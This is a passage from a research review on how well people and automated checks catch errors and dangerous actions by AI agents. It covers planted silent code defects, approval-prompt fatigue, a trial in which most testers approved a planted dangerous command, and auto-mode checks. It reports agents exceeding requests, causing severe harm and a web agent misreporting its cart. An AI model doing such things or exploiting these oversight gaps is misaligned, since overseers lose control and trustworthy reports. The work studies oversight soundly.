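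The statistical analysis supports the role of trust. Each additional point of confidence in the AI's ability to do a task, on a five-point scale, was associated with about half the odds of reporting critical thinking, while each additional point of confidence in one's own ability was associated with about 30% higher odds. General trust in AI made no detectable difference once the analysis included task-specific confidence. Lee and colleagues didn't measure the stakes of each task, so the evidence about stakes comes only from participants' free-text answers.

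People who cared about the result couldn't always check it well. Fifty-eight people said they had trouble inspecting the AI's answers, for example because they didn't know the subject. Similarly, a client who can't read the target language will have trouble checking a translation, however much depends on it.

Surveys like these can't measure a catch rate, because nobody knows which errors the respondents missed. People also tend to describe themselves as careful, and they can't report decisions they didn't notice making, such as accepting a meeting summary without wondering whether it was wrong.

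An experiment by Singh and colleagues, summarized in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, suggests that what reviewers do could differ greatly from what they say. They asked 385 developers to accept or reject small code changes labelled as written by a human or an AI. The label had no statistically supported effect, although 65% of the surveyed reviewers reported less initial trust in AI-written code. More complex code made developers more likely to accept incorrect changes, while the surveyed reviewers said they would hardly ever accept a complex feature without an explanation. The experiment and the survey involved different tasks and people, so the results don't directly contradict each other, but they are a good reason not to treat the survey answers as a record of behaviour.

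### Raising the stakes

Johnson (2026), in *Raising the Stakes*, randomly assigned people to lower or higher stakes. Participants judged from pictures whether invented creatures made of eight blocks had a made-up bone disease, diagnosed by at least two symptoms. They judged 40 pictures alone, then the same 40 in a different order with advice from an AI that was wrong about 12 of them.

In the low-stakes group, the disease was mild and its treatment carried little risk. Participants expected a £1.50 bonus, which would shrink if their accuracy fell below 75%. In the raised-stakes group, the disease was life-threatening, the treatment was invasive and a warning appeared on the screen. Participants expected a £4.50 bonus, which would shrink if their accuracy fell below 90%. Johnson eventually paid everyone the full £4.50. After exclusions, the low-stakes group had 24 people and the raised-stakes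 group had 28.

With AI advice, the raised-stakes group took longer over each diagnosis, by a little under half a standard deviation (d = 0.44), as Johnson had expected. It also accepted more wrong advice (r = 0.27, a small to medium effect), and there was no significant difference in accuracy. Johnson had expected the group to accept less wrong advice and be more accurate.

A narrower measure considers only pictures that a participant had diagnosed correctly alone and that the AI then got wrong. The median participant kept the correct answer 42% of the time under low stakes and 33% under raised stakes, a difference that fell just short of significance (p = 0.054). A randomly chosen person from the low-stakes group would do better on this measure than one from the raised-stakes group about 65% of the time, counting ties as half, where 50% would mean no difference. When the AI was right and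 the participant had been wrong, the two groups switched to the correct answer at similar rates, with medians of 61% and 67%.

Johnson also modelled how these outcomes varied with decision time. Under low stakes, an extra standard deviation of time was associated with about three times the odds of keeping a correct answer despite wrong advice (odds ratio 3.09). Raised stakes multiplied that ratio by 0.32, and the 95% interval for this interaction excluded zero effect. Johnson concludes that under raised stakes, people deferred more to wrong advice the longer they deliberated.

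The estimates support a weaker conclusion. Multiplying 3.09 by 0.32 gives about 1, so under raised stakes the association between longer deliberation and better resistance to wrong advice almost disappeared, but it did not reverse.

Even under low stakes, the same extra time went with 42% lower odds of accepting correct advice when the participant's own answer had been wrong. People who deliberated longer seem to have stuck to their own answers more, whether those answers were right or not. Since Johnson didn't assign anyone to take more or less time, difficulty or hesitation could also explain part of these patterns.

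It is unclear how far the results apply to ordinary review. The sample was 52 crowd workers, and the raised-stakes group had a different bonus size, disease description and accuracy target. A 90% target may have seemed unattainable with an AI that was right 70% of the time. Both groups gave the task a median importance of 5 out of 5, so there is no direct evidence that one group felt the stakes were higher. However, so many people chose the top score that the question may have failed to detect a difference.

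More importantly for reviewers with too much to read, the stakes applied to the whole task, so nobody had to choose between checking a dangerous case and a harmless one. The experiment therefore tests whether people check better when everything seems to matter more, but not whether they would choose the right things to check.

Johnson suggests that the pictures were hard to judge, so people under pressure doubted themselves and deferred to the AI. If so, higher stakes might help more when reviewers have something reliable to check against, such as a source document. That would fit the problem Lee and colleagues' respondents described, of wanting to check an answer but not knowing how.

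### A small bonus and some extra typing

A larger experiment varied both stakes and effort in the same task. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 crowd workers to check greenhouse-gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves. Each person checked ten tables. Only the last seven counted towards the results, and four of those came with a suggestion that contained an error.

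Half the participants could win a £0.75 bonus if they were among the most accurate 10%, but this had no meaningful effect on accuracy. The bonus averaged only 7.5 pence per person, on top of £1.95 for the task, and participants who didn't expect to reach the top tenth had little reason to try for it. Beck and colleagues also suggest that people may already have been doing their best. The result is decent evidence that a small prize doesn't improve checking, but very weak evidence of what a reviewer would do if an error could injure someone.

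Requiring more effort to object to a figure did change behaviour. Half the participants only had to mark a figure as wrong, while the other half also had to type the correct value. Those who had to type objected less often and let more errors through. The abstract of *Bias in the Loop*, as later published in the *Harvard Data Science Review*, presents this as a drawback of the extra step.

The preprint's results are more mixed, because people who had to type also rejected fewer correct figures. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher (68% against 66%), but the difference disappeared in a regression that controlled for other factors. In signal-detection terms, typing seems to have raised people's threshold for objecting without much changing their ability to tell right from wrong. A higher threshold would be undesirable in a hospital, where missing a dosing error is usually much worse than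 raising an unnecessary query.

The extra effort came after a participant had spotted an error, so the experiment doesn't fully test the prediction that people skip checks that take work. But the result does suggest an easy improvement. Beck and colleagues recommend having one group of people flag errors and another correct them, so that nobody saves work by overlooking a problem.

Participants spent about as long on wrong suggestions (54 seconds on average) as on correct ones (55 seconds). How many errors they caught depended heavily on the type of error. They caught 82% of errors that altered the number itself, such as confused digits, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required understanding the reporting rules to spot.

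People who spent more time on the whole task missed fewer errors, after controlling for other factors, but they also objected to more correct figures. Beck and colleagues found a stronger link between performance and attitudes to AI. Participants who had viewed AI more favourably in a survey a week earlier missed more errors, while sceptics objected to more correct figures but were more accurate overall.

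Half the participants saw three correct suggestions first and the other half saw three wrong ones, but this made no meaningful difference to how they handled the next seven. Research on complacency suggests that people would check less carefully after a good start. Three correct suggestions may be too few to create that effect, especially since some users of coding agents give hundreds of approvals in a day.

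### Doubting the answer or doubting the subject

Neither experiment shows what happens when one item in a queue looks more important than the next. Blanchard and colleagues draw a useful distinction here. *Output-based* skepticism comes from noticing something in the answer, such as two figures in a summary that don't add up. *Category-based* skepticism comes from knowing that a type of content is risky, as when a reader checks every drug dose, however plausible it looks.

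Category-based doubt matters most when nothing in the answer reveals the error, but there is little evidence about it. Of the 18 studies in Blanchard and colleagues' table, 14 manipulated cues in the output, one manipulated no cue, and only three fall under category-based cues. None of those three tested whether riskier subject matter brings closer checking. One gave people descriptions of where an AI tends to fail, one trained consultants in prompting, and one personalized the arguments in political debates.

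Some of the other studies used high-stakes material, such as medical questions, but included no low-stakes material for comparison. If participants in a medical study check carefully, we can't tell whether the subject was the reason. This gap is in the studies of generative AI that Blanchard and colleagues reviewed. In related work on older systems, Saragih and Morrison (2021), for example, studied how the significance of a decision affects whether people accept an algorithm's advice.

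Comparing medical answers with recipes wouldn't be enough to show that higher stakes lead to more checking, however, because Blanchard and colleagues define a risky category as one that is more error-prone *or* has higher stakes. If people checked the medical answers more, they might be responding to the harm an error could do or to a belief that AI is bad at medicine. The survey of code reviewers can't separate these two explanations either.

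### An experiment that separates error rates from stakes

A better experiment would vary the likelihood of error and the stakes independently across items, and give reviewers too little time to check everything. Suppose a reviewer receives 100 tables of figures extracted by an AI, can check 50, and loses points for every error that gets through. There are 25 tables of each type, and the entries below show the expected loss from leaving one unchecked.

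| | An error costs 50 points | An error costs 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of tables contain an error | 10 | 1 |
| 2% of tables contain an error | 1 | 0.1 |

Every reviewer should begin with the 25 tables that are both high-stakes and unreliable. Their other 25 checks show what guides them, because the high-stakes, reliable tables and the low-stakes, unreliable ones are equally worth checking. Reviewers who go by stakes would choose the high-stakes tables, those who go by error rate would choose the unreliable ones, and those who go by expected loss would have no reason to prefer either.

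The researcher could then reduce the lower error rate from 2% to 0.5% without changing the penalties. Checking a reliable, high-penalty table would now be worth only 0.25 points, compared with 1 point for an unreliable, low-penalty one. Reviewers who knew about the change and still preferred to check the high-penalty tables would be giving too much weight to stakes. Telling half the reviewers the error rates, and leaving the rest to learn them from experience, would show whether people ignore error rates or just don't know them.

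The design could also separate felt stakes from real ones. The same table, with the same planted error, could have a heading about drug doses for some reviewers and about office supplies for others. The penalty printed beside the table would sometimes match how serious the heading sounds and sometimes not. If reviewers spent longer on drug doses even when the penalty was only 5 points, the alarming subject would be drawing attention away from tables with larger penalties.

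Measuring which tables people open would be fairly easy, but measuring how many errors they catch would take hundreds of reviewers. Twenty-five tables with a 2% error rate contain half an error on average. Estimating a catch rate of around 50% to within five percentage points takes about 384 errors, so the researcher would need nearly 770 reviewers even if they all checked all 25 tables. Planting more errors would reduce that number, but the baggage-screening experiments suggest that people would catch a larger share of the errors if they were less rare.

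## Experiments with errors that nothing gives away

Records of ordinary AI use are a poor source of data on silent errors because they mostly contain errors that somebody noticed. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) analysed 20,574 sessions with coding agents in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, but counted a failure only if the developer pushed back.

Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, tried to avoid this problem by having an AI model label 100,000 ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. The model identified some kind of failure in 63% of them, and in 79% of the failures the user gave no sign that anything was wrong. Users may still have noticed some of these failures, because most of the conversations consisted of one request and one answer, and a user who spots a bad answer may just leave. In longer conversations, users gave no sign in 50% of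 the failures.

Experiments with planted errors avoid this uncertainty.

### A coding agent with hidden defects

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, began by interviewing 12 regular users of generative AI. Like the reviewers in the surveys, these users said they matched their checking to the stakes, and also to the time they had and their confidence in the AI. But some also relied on noticing a problem to prompt them to check. One didn't go through much of an agent's work "unless it is not working". Another was reminded to check things when an AI cited an article that didn't exist.

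The researchers then ran an experiment with 36 people who knew at least basic Python. Each participant used a coding agent to write six short functions that a gym might need. The agent got two right. Two had a blatant defect, such as returning nothing, that made an automatic check fail and display a comment about the problem. The other two had a silent defect, meaning the code was wrong but passed the check. Participants had to pass the check before handing in their work, and the researchers warned them in the instructions that it covered only basic behaviour. They could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples or question the agent.

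Participants found and fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome, or 39%. Advanced programmers fixed 57% and beginners 17%, but the groups were small, with seven and six people. Frequent users of AI agents did no better than other participants. The type of defect affected the fix rate even more than skill did.

| Task | Silent defect | Fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Billing: total each member's charges | Ignores refunds | 9 of 12 |
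| Tags: merge duplicate class tags | Treats "HIIT" and "hiit" as different when sorting | 6 of 12 |
| Waitlist: order the requests for a place | Keeps a member's first listed request, not the earliest | 5 of 11 |
| Equipment: report each machine's status | Keeps the first listed reading, not the latest | 4 of 12 |
| Attendance: list who came to each class | Drops members from their second class | 3 of 12 |
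| Conflicts: merge overlapping classes | Also merges back-to-back classes | 1 of 12 |

In the billing task, the function had to calculate each member's total from approved charges, refunds and cancellations. The agent's code ignored refunds, as if they were cancellations, instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the example supplied with the task or testing a cancelled charge wouldn't necessarily expose this error. A good test is an approved charge with a refund of the same amount. The total should be zero, but the faulty function returns the full charge.

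Billing had the highest catch rate of the six tasks. It was the only one about money, so reviewers may have caught more errors because the stakes felt high. But a refund is also an easier case to think of than two classes that meet at the same minute, and one task isn't enough to tell these explanations apart.

### Where the checking broke down

Dissanayake and colleagues used logs, messages and video to work out how far each participant got with each silent defect.

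| What happened | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required check | 6 |
| Did some generic checking, such as rerunning the example | 23 |
| Tested for a plausible problem, but not the actual one | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but misread it | 5 |
| Recognized the defect but didn't manage to fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

Participants did some extra checking in 92% of the tasks, so a manager who tracked only whether they checked more than the minimum would have seen almost no problem. Only six of the 43 failures came from doing nothing extra. The most common problem was checking without a particular risk in mind, for example by asking the agent to check its own code. Agents have a similar weakness. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), they treated a tool's result as a problem about 91% of the time when the tool visibly failed, but only 59% of the time when it returned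 a plausible wrong value.

After three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had done. They then fixed 51% of the silent defects in the second round, up from 28% in the first. They did extra checking as often as before, but it was more productive. They recognized the defect in 11 of the 15 cases where they had produced evidence of it in the first round, and in 19 of 20 in the second. Some of this improvement may have come from participants learning what the experiment was about. After failing a task, one participant suspected "a trap in the questions" and checked more thoroughly.

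A visible failure may also have made people more alert. When a silent defect came right after a visible failure, participants fixed 12 of 24 (50%). When a correct task came in between, they fixed 1 of 11 (9%). Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that a failure puts people on guard and that a single success may be enough to make them complacent.

The evidence for this idea is thin. Only six people had a correct task between the visible failure and the silent defect, and for them the silent defect was always the last task of the round, when they may have been tired. Participants fixed 39% of the silent defects that came before the round's visible failure, so if the extra alertness had only worn off, the rate should have dropped to about 39% rather than 9%. The counts also don't quite add up. The paper's overall figure for silent defects after a visible failure, 40% of 35, implies 14 fixes instead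 of 13, and one more fix in the smaller group would double its rate.

### A web agent's small mistakes

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied mistakes that Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser, had made on its own. Most of the authors work at Microsoft Research. The team ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. Eight people took part in both the first and the second.

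In the first study, participants asked the agent how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of day tickets. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six cases the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it, which only three participants noticed. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington state, whose residents pay a different price, and only two participants noticed. In another task, a participant ordering food read in the agent's log that it had added three items to the cart and believed it, although the cart held only two.

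Such things are easy to miss in a long log. In *HANSEL*, Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) reviewed 96 web-agent runs and judged that only a quarter of the steps were needed to verify the answer. Summaries are shorter, but they can hide the step that went wrong. In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' second study, people who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. Participants correctly assessed 39% of wrong answers when they had a flowchart of the process, and 65% when they had a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The two displays were used with different tasks, so some of this gap may reflect task difficulty.

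For the third study, the researchers built a new interface around the list of requirements and assumptions, with links to the evidence for each. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, four with the original interface and four with the new one. Half of the answers were wrong. The paper doesn't report how many wrong answers participants caught, so the counts in this table are calculated from the averages it gives.

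| | Original interface | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Answers judged correctly | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Average time taken when catching one | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when catching one (out of 7) | 3.5 | 4.2 |
| Average confidence when missing one (out of 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

People caught errors faster with the new interface, but they didn't catch more of them. The small gain in accuracy came entirely from rejecting two fewer correct answers. People who missed an error became considerably more confident.

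The green check marks may have contributed to this. The researchers wrote the display by hand from the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly claimed to have met got a check mark. A reviewer who relied on the check marks would have overlooked the step that needed attention.

These effects are very uncertain because there were so few participants. When people caught an error, the 95% interval for the change in time runs from 1.5 standard deviations faster to 0.1 slower. When they missed one, the interval for the rise in confidence runs from almost zero to 1.9 standard deviations. Zhang and colleagues tested a similar tool with 14 people and also found that it saved time, at least on the tasks that people completed correctly.

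### Labels that attract attention

A failed check is a good reason to look harder at code. A label showing who wrote the code is a weaker reason, but also affects where people look.

*Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) tracked the eye movements of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed four short Python files. People wrote all the code, but the researchers labelled some blocks as the work of a fictional AI tool. Each block had the label for some participants but not others, so differences in the code can't explain the results.

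Participants looked longer at labelled code, especially when it was complex. The label added about 15 seconds of gaze time (60%) on a 25-line block and about 5 seconds (33%) on a six-line block with nested conditions. The label made little difference on very short blocks. Twenty of the 32 participants said they reviewed labelled and unlabelled code in the same way.

The label didn't change how far people's eyes jumped between points. Khojah and colleagues treat shorter jumps as a sign of more thorough reading, so they conclude that people spent more time on labelled code without reviewing it more thoroughly. That may be too harsh, because someone who reads a block twice makes jumps of the same length as someone who reads it once, and might find a bug the second time. The researchers planted faults in the files but didn't measure whether participants found them, so the experiment shows that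 a label can shift reviewers' attention, but not whether this helps them find faults.

It is also unclear which feature of the label attracted attention. The label highlighted the block and included the prompt that had supposedly produced the code, and 14 participants said they used the prompt in their review. Some went back and forth between the prompt and the code, which would take time even if a person had written the code. A highlighted note from a human author might have had a similar effect.

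Yabesi, Amini and colleagues (2026), in *An Eye for Trust*, tested a label closer to how high the stakes feel, and measured accuracy. They asked 37 students to review six bug fixes for a Java program, presented as the work of human developers. The researchers varied whether a fix was marked high or low priority but kept the code the same. Students spent an average of 449 seconds on each high-priority fix and 406 on each low-priority one. They judged 70% of the high-priority fixes correctly, compared with 63% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.3).

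The extra time may still have helped. If there were about 111 reviews under each label, the data are compatible with anything from a loss of about 5 percentage points to a gain of about 19. Unlike a reviewer with a long queue, students also had up to ten minutes for every fix, so spending longer on one didn't leave less time for another.

Students also rated fixes labeled high-priority as better overall, even though the code was the same. Labeling something as important could therefore make reviewers look at it longer and also judge it more favorably. Most students (68%) said that urgency hadn't affected their decisions to accept or reject a fix.

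### Time, gaze and confidence as measures of scrutiny

In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, tasks in which participants fixed the silent defect took 10.8 minutes on average, compared with 5.8 minutes for the rest. Part of this difference is a result of finding the defect, because the 10.8 minutes include the time spent repairing the code. The difference therefore doesn't show on its own that people would catch more errors if they took longer.

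Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) provide a cleaner comparison in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, because their participants didn't have to repair anything. They showed 86 programmers short functions with AI-written assertions, which are lines of code that test whether a function's result is right. The programmers took 123 seconds on average to catch an incorrect assertion and 97 seconds to wrongly accept one. Catching one therefore took 27% longer, compared with 86% longer for the tasks with repairs.

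Even the 27% may partly result from finding the error. When ten other programmers thought aloud during the same kind of task, they often suspected an assertion first and then worked through an example to confirm that it failed. People can also check faster without missing more errors. With the new interface for Magentic-UI, they caught the same number in less time.

Gaze is even harder to interpret. Across all the silent-defect tasks in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, people who fixed the defect made fewer fixations (pauses of the eye) per minute than people who missed it. But the 16 participants who fixed one silent defect and missed the other made more fixations per minute on the one they fixed. *From Gaze to Guidance* (2026) describes a different ambiguity, in which an assistant sometimes misclassified rereading and cross-checking as confusion.

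People can also look at an error without recognizing it. In *Attention Capture Is Not Detection*, Deng (2026) asked 59 people whether images contained AI edits and tracked their gaze by webcam. Implausible edits, such as a toaster in place of a dog, didn't attract significantly more gaze than plausible ones, such as a cat in place of the dog. But once people had looked at an edit, they were more likely to recognize it if it was implausible. More attention therefore does little to help people recognize an error that looks normal.

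Confidence was the least useful measure. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 for 34 (79%) of the 43 silent defects they failed to fix. The programmers in Kaufman and colleagues' experiment accurately judged 74% of correct assertions and 49% of incorrect ones, which gives a d′ of about 0.6. Their confidence averaged about 4 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong. Explanations that left out part of what an assertion did made them more confident than no explanation did, but not more accurate.

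Asking people how thoroughly they had checked worked somewhat better. The 16 participants who fixed one silent defect but missed the other rated their checking 0.93 points higher, on a five-point scale, for the defect they fixed. But they gave these ratings after the task, and finding a defect may have convinced them that they had been thorough. The ratings were also no use for comparing participants.

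Keystroke counts could be a misleading measure of attention. On tasks where participants fixed the silent defect, they spent 62% of the time not typing, compared with 43% on tasks where they didn't fix it. They may have been reading or thinking, so software that treats inactivity as inattention could flag the most careful reviewers.

### Planted errors and real ones

Errors that nothing gives away are also common outside experiments that plant them. *SoK* (2026) reviews an AI security contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA. It reports that 20 of 53 software patches from one AI tool and 26 of 57 from another passed every automatic check but had faults that only manual review caught.

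The catch rates are harder to generalize. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, a third of the functions had a silent defect and another third failed visibly, so participants had plenty of reason to be suspicious. Reviewers who see far fewer errors may catch a smaller share of them, as people did in the baggage-screening experiments. But no real gym depended on the participants' work, and one said the tasks "felt low stakes", so someone reviewing a payment system they know well might do much better.

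The choice of defects may matter more than any of this. The catch rate would have been about 75% if every silent defect had been as easy to catch as the one in the billing task, and about 8% if every one had been as hard to catch as the one in the conflicts task. Nobody knows which defect better represents the mix of silent errors that AI systems make in real work.

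## Approving an agent's actions: a large trial and product records

The reviewers in those experiments had several minutes to examine finished work. An approval prompt, by contrast, shows the reviewer one proposed action in the middle of a task, while the agent waits for an answer.

### What the person sees

In its manual mode, Claude Code (Anthropic's coding agent) stops before editing a file or running a command and shows the user the proposed action. The user can allow the action, refuse it, or tell the agent not to ask again about actions of that kind. Users can also write allow-rules, which let matching commands run without a prompt. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes other agents that ask the user to approve a whole plan or to grant wider access than the agent had at the start. Some let the user attach changes to an approval.

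The approval prompt usually shows a command rather than what the command will do to the user's files. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* found that uninformative prompts contributed to 31 of the 290 incidents it examined. In 80 of the incidents, people had let the agent act without asking them.

That choice is common. According to Anthropic, about half of active command-line users had written an allow-rule for shell commands by June 2026, and 62% had switched prompts off at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for such commands. A quarter of interactive sessions began with prompts switched off. Approval records therefore leave out many actions that agents took without asking.

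### A dangerous command among routine ones

In 2026, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what looked like an ordinary coding study. They worked in an environment set up for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage.

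Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. Anthropic also ran the same commands through the automated check in Claude Code's "auto mode", in which a model reviews each action in place of the user. The check blocked 937 (89%). The full breakdown can be calculated from these totals and the number of cases in which only the tester or only the check stopped the command.

| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed the command |
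|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Testers refused 15% of the commands that the check blocked and 5% of those it allowed, so they were least useful where the check failed. Having them review the commands it allowed would have raised the number stopped from 937 to only 943.

Because the command was clearly dangerous, the trial mostly measures whether people read the prompt rather than whether they can recognize a subtle problem. Its main omission is a false-alarm rate. If the testers refused 3% of harmless commands, as ordinary users do, their d′ would be about 0.8, lower than that of the experts who reviewed assessments of teaching videos. A higher false-alarm rate would reduce it further.

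Testers also refused dangerous commands less often as sessions went on, from about 17% of them early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This fits *approval fatigue*, in which people who face one prompt after another stop paying attention to what they approve.

People may stop reading the prompts because they are tired, as the name suggests, but also because the prompts all look alike, or because they have seen fifty harmless commands and expect the next one to be harmless too. One developer interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* gave similarity as the reason: "it's asking for similar permissions. So after that, I stopped caring". A break might help a tired reviewer, but it wouldn't help one who has decided that the prompts don't matter.

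Differences between testers may also explain part of the drop. Anthropic doesn't report whether the timing of the dangerous prompt was random. If it wasn't, people who click quickly may have been more likely to see 50 prompts before the dangerous one, and they may have been careless from the start.

Fatigue also can't explain why about 83% of testers approved the dangerous command even early in a session. They may have brought the habit of clicking "yes" from other work, or they may not have cared much about an environment that held none of their own files. Developers protecting their own projects might do better. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful, and real dangerous commands are often harder to recognize than the planted ones.

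No independent replication of the trial appears to exist yet. The programmer Simon Willison, who has long warned about the security of coding agents, accepts that asking people to click "OK" every few steps doesn't produce safe behavior. He points out that the check would have let through 11% of the dangerous commands. He also asks for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claims about resisting attacks.

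The 89% is less reliable than the 13.6% because it depends heavily on which commands the researchers chose. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published earlier in 2026, reports that the check missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions that agents had attempted in real sessions. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) found that the check did much worse on another set of tasks. Anthropic also sells the product, so it had a commercial interest in showing that users could safely stop reading prompts. These are good reasons to doubt the exact size of the gap between people and the check, but they don't explain why so few people objected to a clearly dangerous command.

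### Do people read plans and skip commands?

Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of permission requests. This may be because people scrutinize whatever looks like a decision and skip whatever looks routine. The trial supports the second part of this explanation, since the dangerous command appeared in the same kind of box as the harmless ones and most testers treated it the same way.

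The rejection rates are much weaker evidence, because a 3% rejection rate is compatible with almost any rate of catching dangerous requests. Suppose one request in a thousand is dangerous. A perfect reviewer who refused only those would reject 0.1% of requests, a thirtieth of the real figure. A reviewer who refused 3% of requests at random would match the real figure while approving 97% of the dangerous ones.

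Most commands seem to be safe. When Anthropic tested its check on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions, the check blocked only 0.4% of the harmless ones. Users could lose little by approving the rest. Rejecting much more than 3% of requests would mostly interrupt useful work.

People also reject some plans as a matter of taste. If a product lets users approve a plan and attach changes, some plans they would otherwise have rejected will count as approved.

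Plans are also easier to review than commands, because they come up less often and people can read them in ordinary language before the work starts. One developer in *Let the Agent Do It?* complained that answering a prompt every few seconds cancels out the time the agent saves. Plans and commands therefore differ in reading effort, which is a factor in the SEEV model, as well as in felt stakes, and the product records can't separate the two effects.

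The records also can't show whether users are becoming careless. Anthropic put the approval rate for permission requests at 93% earlier in 2026 and at 97% in August. If it measured both the same way, the rejection rate more than halved. Users may have been reading less, or the agent may have been making fewer bad requests.

A fairer test would put the same dangerous step in a plan for some testers and in a permission prompt for others. If many more testers caught it in the plan, the 39% would partly reflect closer reading. Giving a third group a permission prompt written as clearly as the plan would show how much of the difference comes from wording.

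*Let the Agent Do It?* asked practitioners how they read permission requests. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% skim and 21% approve by default (they could choose more than one answer). About a third said they had become less careful over time.

Most also said they match their scrutiny to the stakes. About 77% said they check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully, and 64% said they do so when a request is unexpected. These answers are hard to reconcile with a trial in which 86% approved a clearly dangerous command. The survey reached different people and relied on self-reports, so some of the gap may come from respondents overstating how careful they are.

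But the answers could also be sincere. Someone who would check a deletion carefully may still click before reading the command, and so never notice that it is a deletion. A reviewer's sense of the stakes can direct their attention only if the prompt makes the stakes clear at a glance.

### When the prompts say what will happen

An experiment on everyday tasks suggests that people do much better when prompts describe consequences. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) recruited people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. The assistant took 18 actions, 7 of which exceeded the user's request. Each prompt described the action in plain language, including any recipient or amount.

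The 34 people who had to approve every action blocked about 60% of the overreaching ones and allowed 94% of the necessary ones, which gives a d′ of about 1.8. Their choices differed greatly from one action to the next.

| Action nobody had asked for | Share who approved it |
|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% |
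| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% |
| Post publicly that the user is traveling | 21% |

People objected most to the public post, which they couldn't fully take back, and least to a phone call. They seem to have reviewed the actions by how high the stakes felt, and here that worked fairly well. Some approvals may not have been mistakes, since a traveler might be glad of the call.

Yan's study differed from Anthropic's trial in more than its plain wording. Yan's participants saw 18 prompts, more than a third of which overreached, while each tester in the trial saw dozens of prompts and only one planted command. People catch a larger share of problems when problems are common. The comparison therefore suggests that clearer prompts are promising, but it doesn't show how much they would help a developer on the sixtieth request of the afternoon.

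Yan also found that cutting the number of prompts didn't by itself improve decisions. For a second group, a model approved 8 routine actions, leaving 10 prompts. This group blocked 54% of the overreaching actions, slightly fewer than the first group, which saw all 18 prompts. A third group first set their own rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, and mostly chose "ask me". They saw about 11 prompts each, but approved 67% of the overreaching actions that reached them, compared with 40% in the first group.

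The third group may have felt that the actions were already under control because they had set the rules, though Yan's data can't establish this. All three groups reported feeling highly in control. The sessions took only about two minutes of the participants' attention, so they provide little evidence about fatigue over a working day.

### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions covered May and June 2026 and used only accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded each session on two scales. The first measured the severity of any harm, from 0 (a reversible change in the user's own workspace) to 10 (irreversible damage across a company). Deleting rows from a production database scored 7. The second measured how explicitly the user had asked for the action.

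The rate of harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, at severity level 7 or higher, was 6.3% for manually approved sessions and 2.4% for auto-mode sessions. The gap persisted at every severity level Anthropic tested.

But the pipeline may have flagged the two kinds of session differently. Suppose there were 100,000 sessions in each mode, 100 of them contained serious harm, and the pipeline flagged all 100. If it also flagged 1,487 harmless manual sessions and 4,067 harmless automated ones, 6.3% of the flagged manual sessions and 2.4% of the flagged automated ones would be harmful, even though the two modes were equally safe.

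A difference in false flags is plausible because the automated check lets an agent work for longer, which gives the pipeline more activity to flag. But longer sessions also contain more chances to do harm, which would make auto mode look worse. We can't tell which effect is larger without the number of sessions and actions behind each figure.

Users also chose their own mode, and some based the choice on the stakes. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer at the robotics company Nuro who uses auto mode for all his own coding but switches back to manual approval for work that touches other teams. If many people do this, manual sessions will contain more of the work in which a mistake is serious, so more serious harm would occur in them even if both kinds of review were equally good.

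The label "manual" may be misleading too. Someone in manual mode who has set a broad allow-rule doesn't see prompts for the commands the rule covers, so some of the harm may have come from actions that no person reviewed. That would still be evidence against manual mode as people use it, but it wouldn't show that reading prompts is ineffective.

Because a model did the grading, auto-mode sessions will also look safer than they are if the grader misses the same kinds of harm as the automated check. Having people grade a random sample of sessions from each mode, without knowing which mode each session came from, would be more convincing.

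Because of these weaknesses, the flagged sessions give only modest support to the idea that the automated check prevents more harm than typical manual approval. Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to production systems. This advice conflicts with its trial less than it may seem to, because examining one important change is a different task from answering the fiftieth prompt of a session.

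### Can more review make an agent less safe?

If each prompt makes the next one less likely to get a careful reading, asking about harmless actions has a cost beyond the time it takes. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models this cost. An automated guard gives every proposed action a risk score, lets those below a threshold run and sends the rest to a person. After ℓ reviews, the chance that the person judges a dangerous action correctly is

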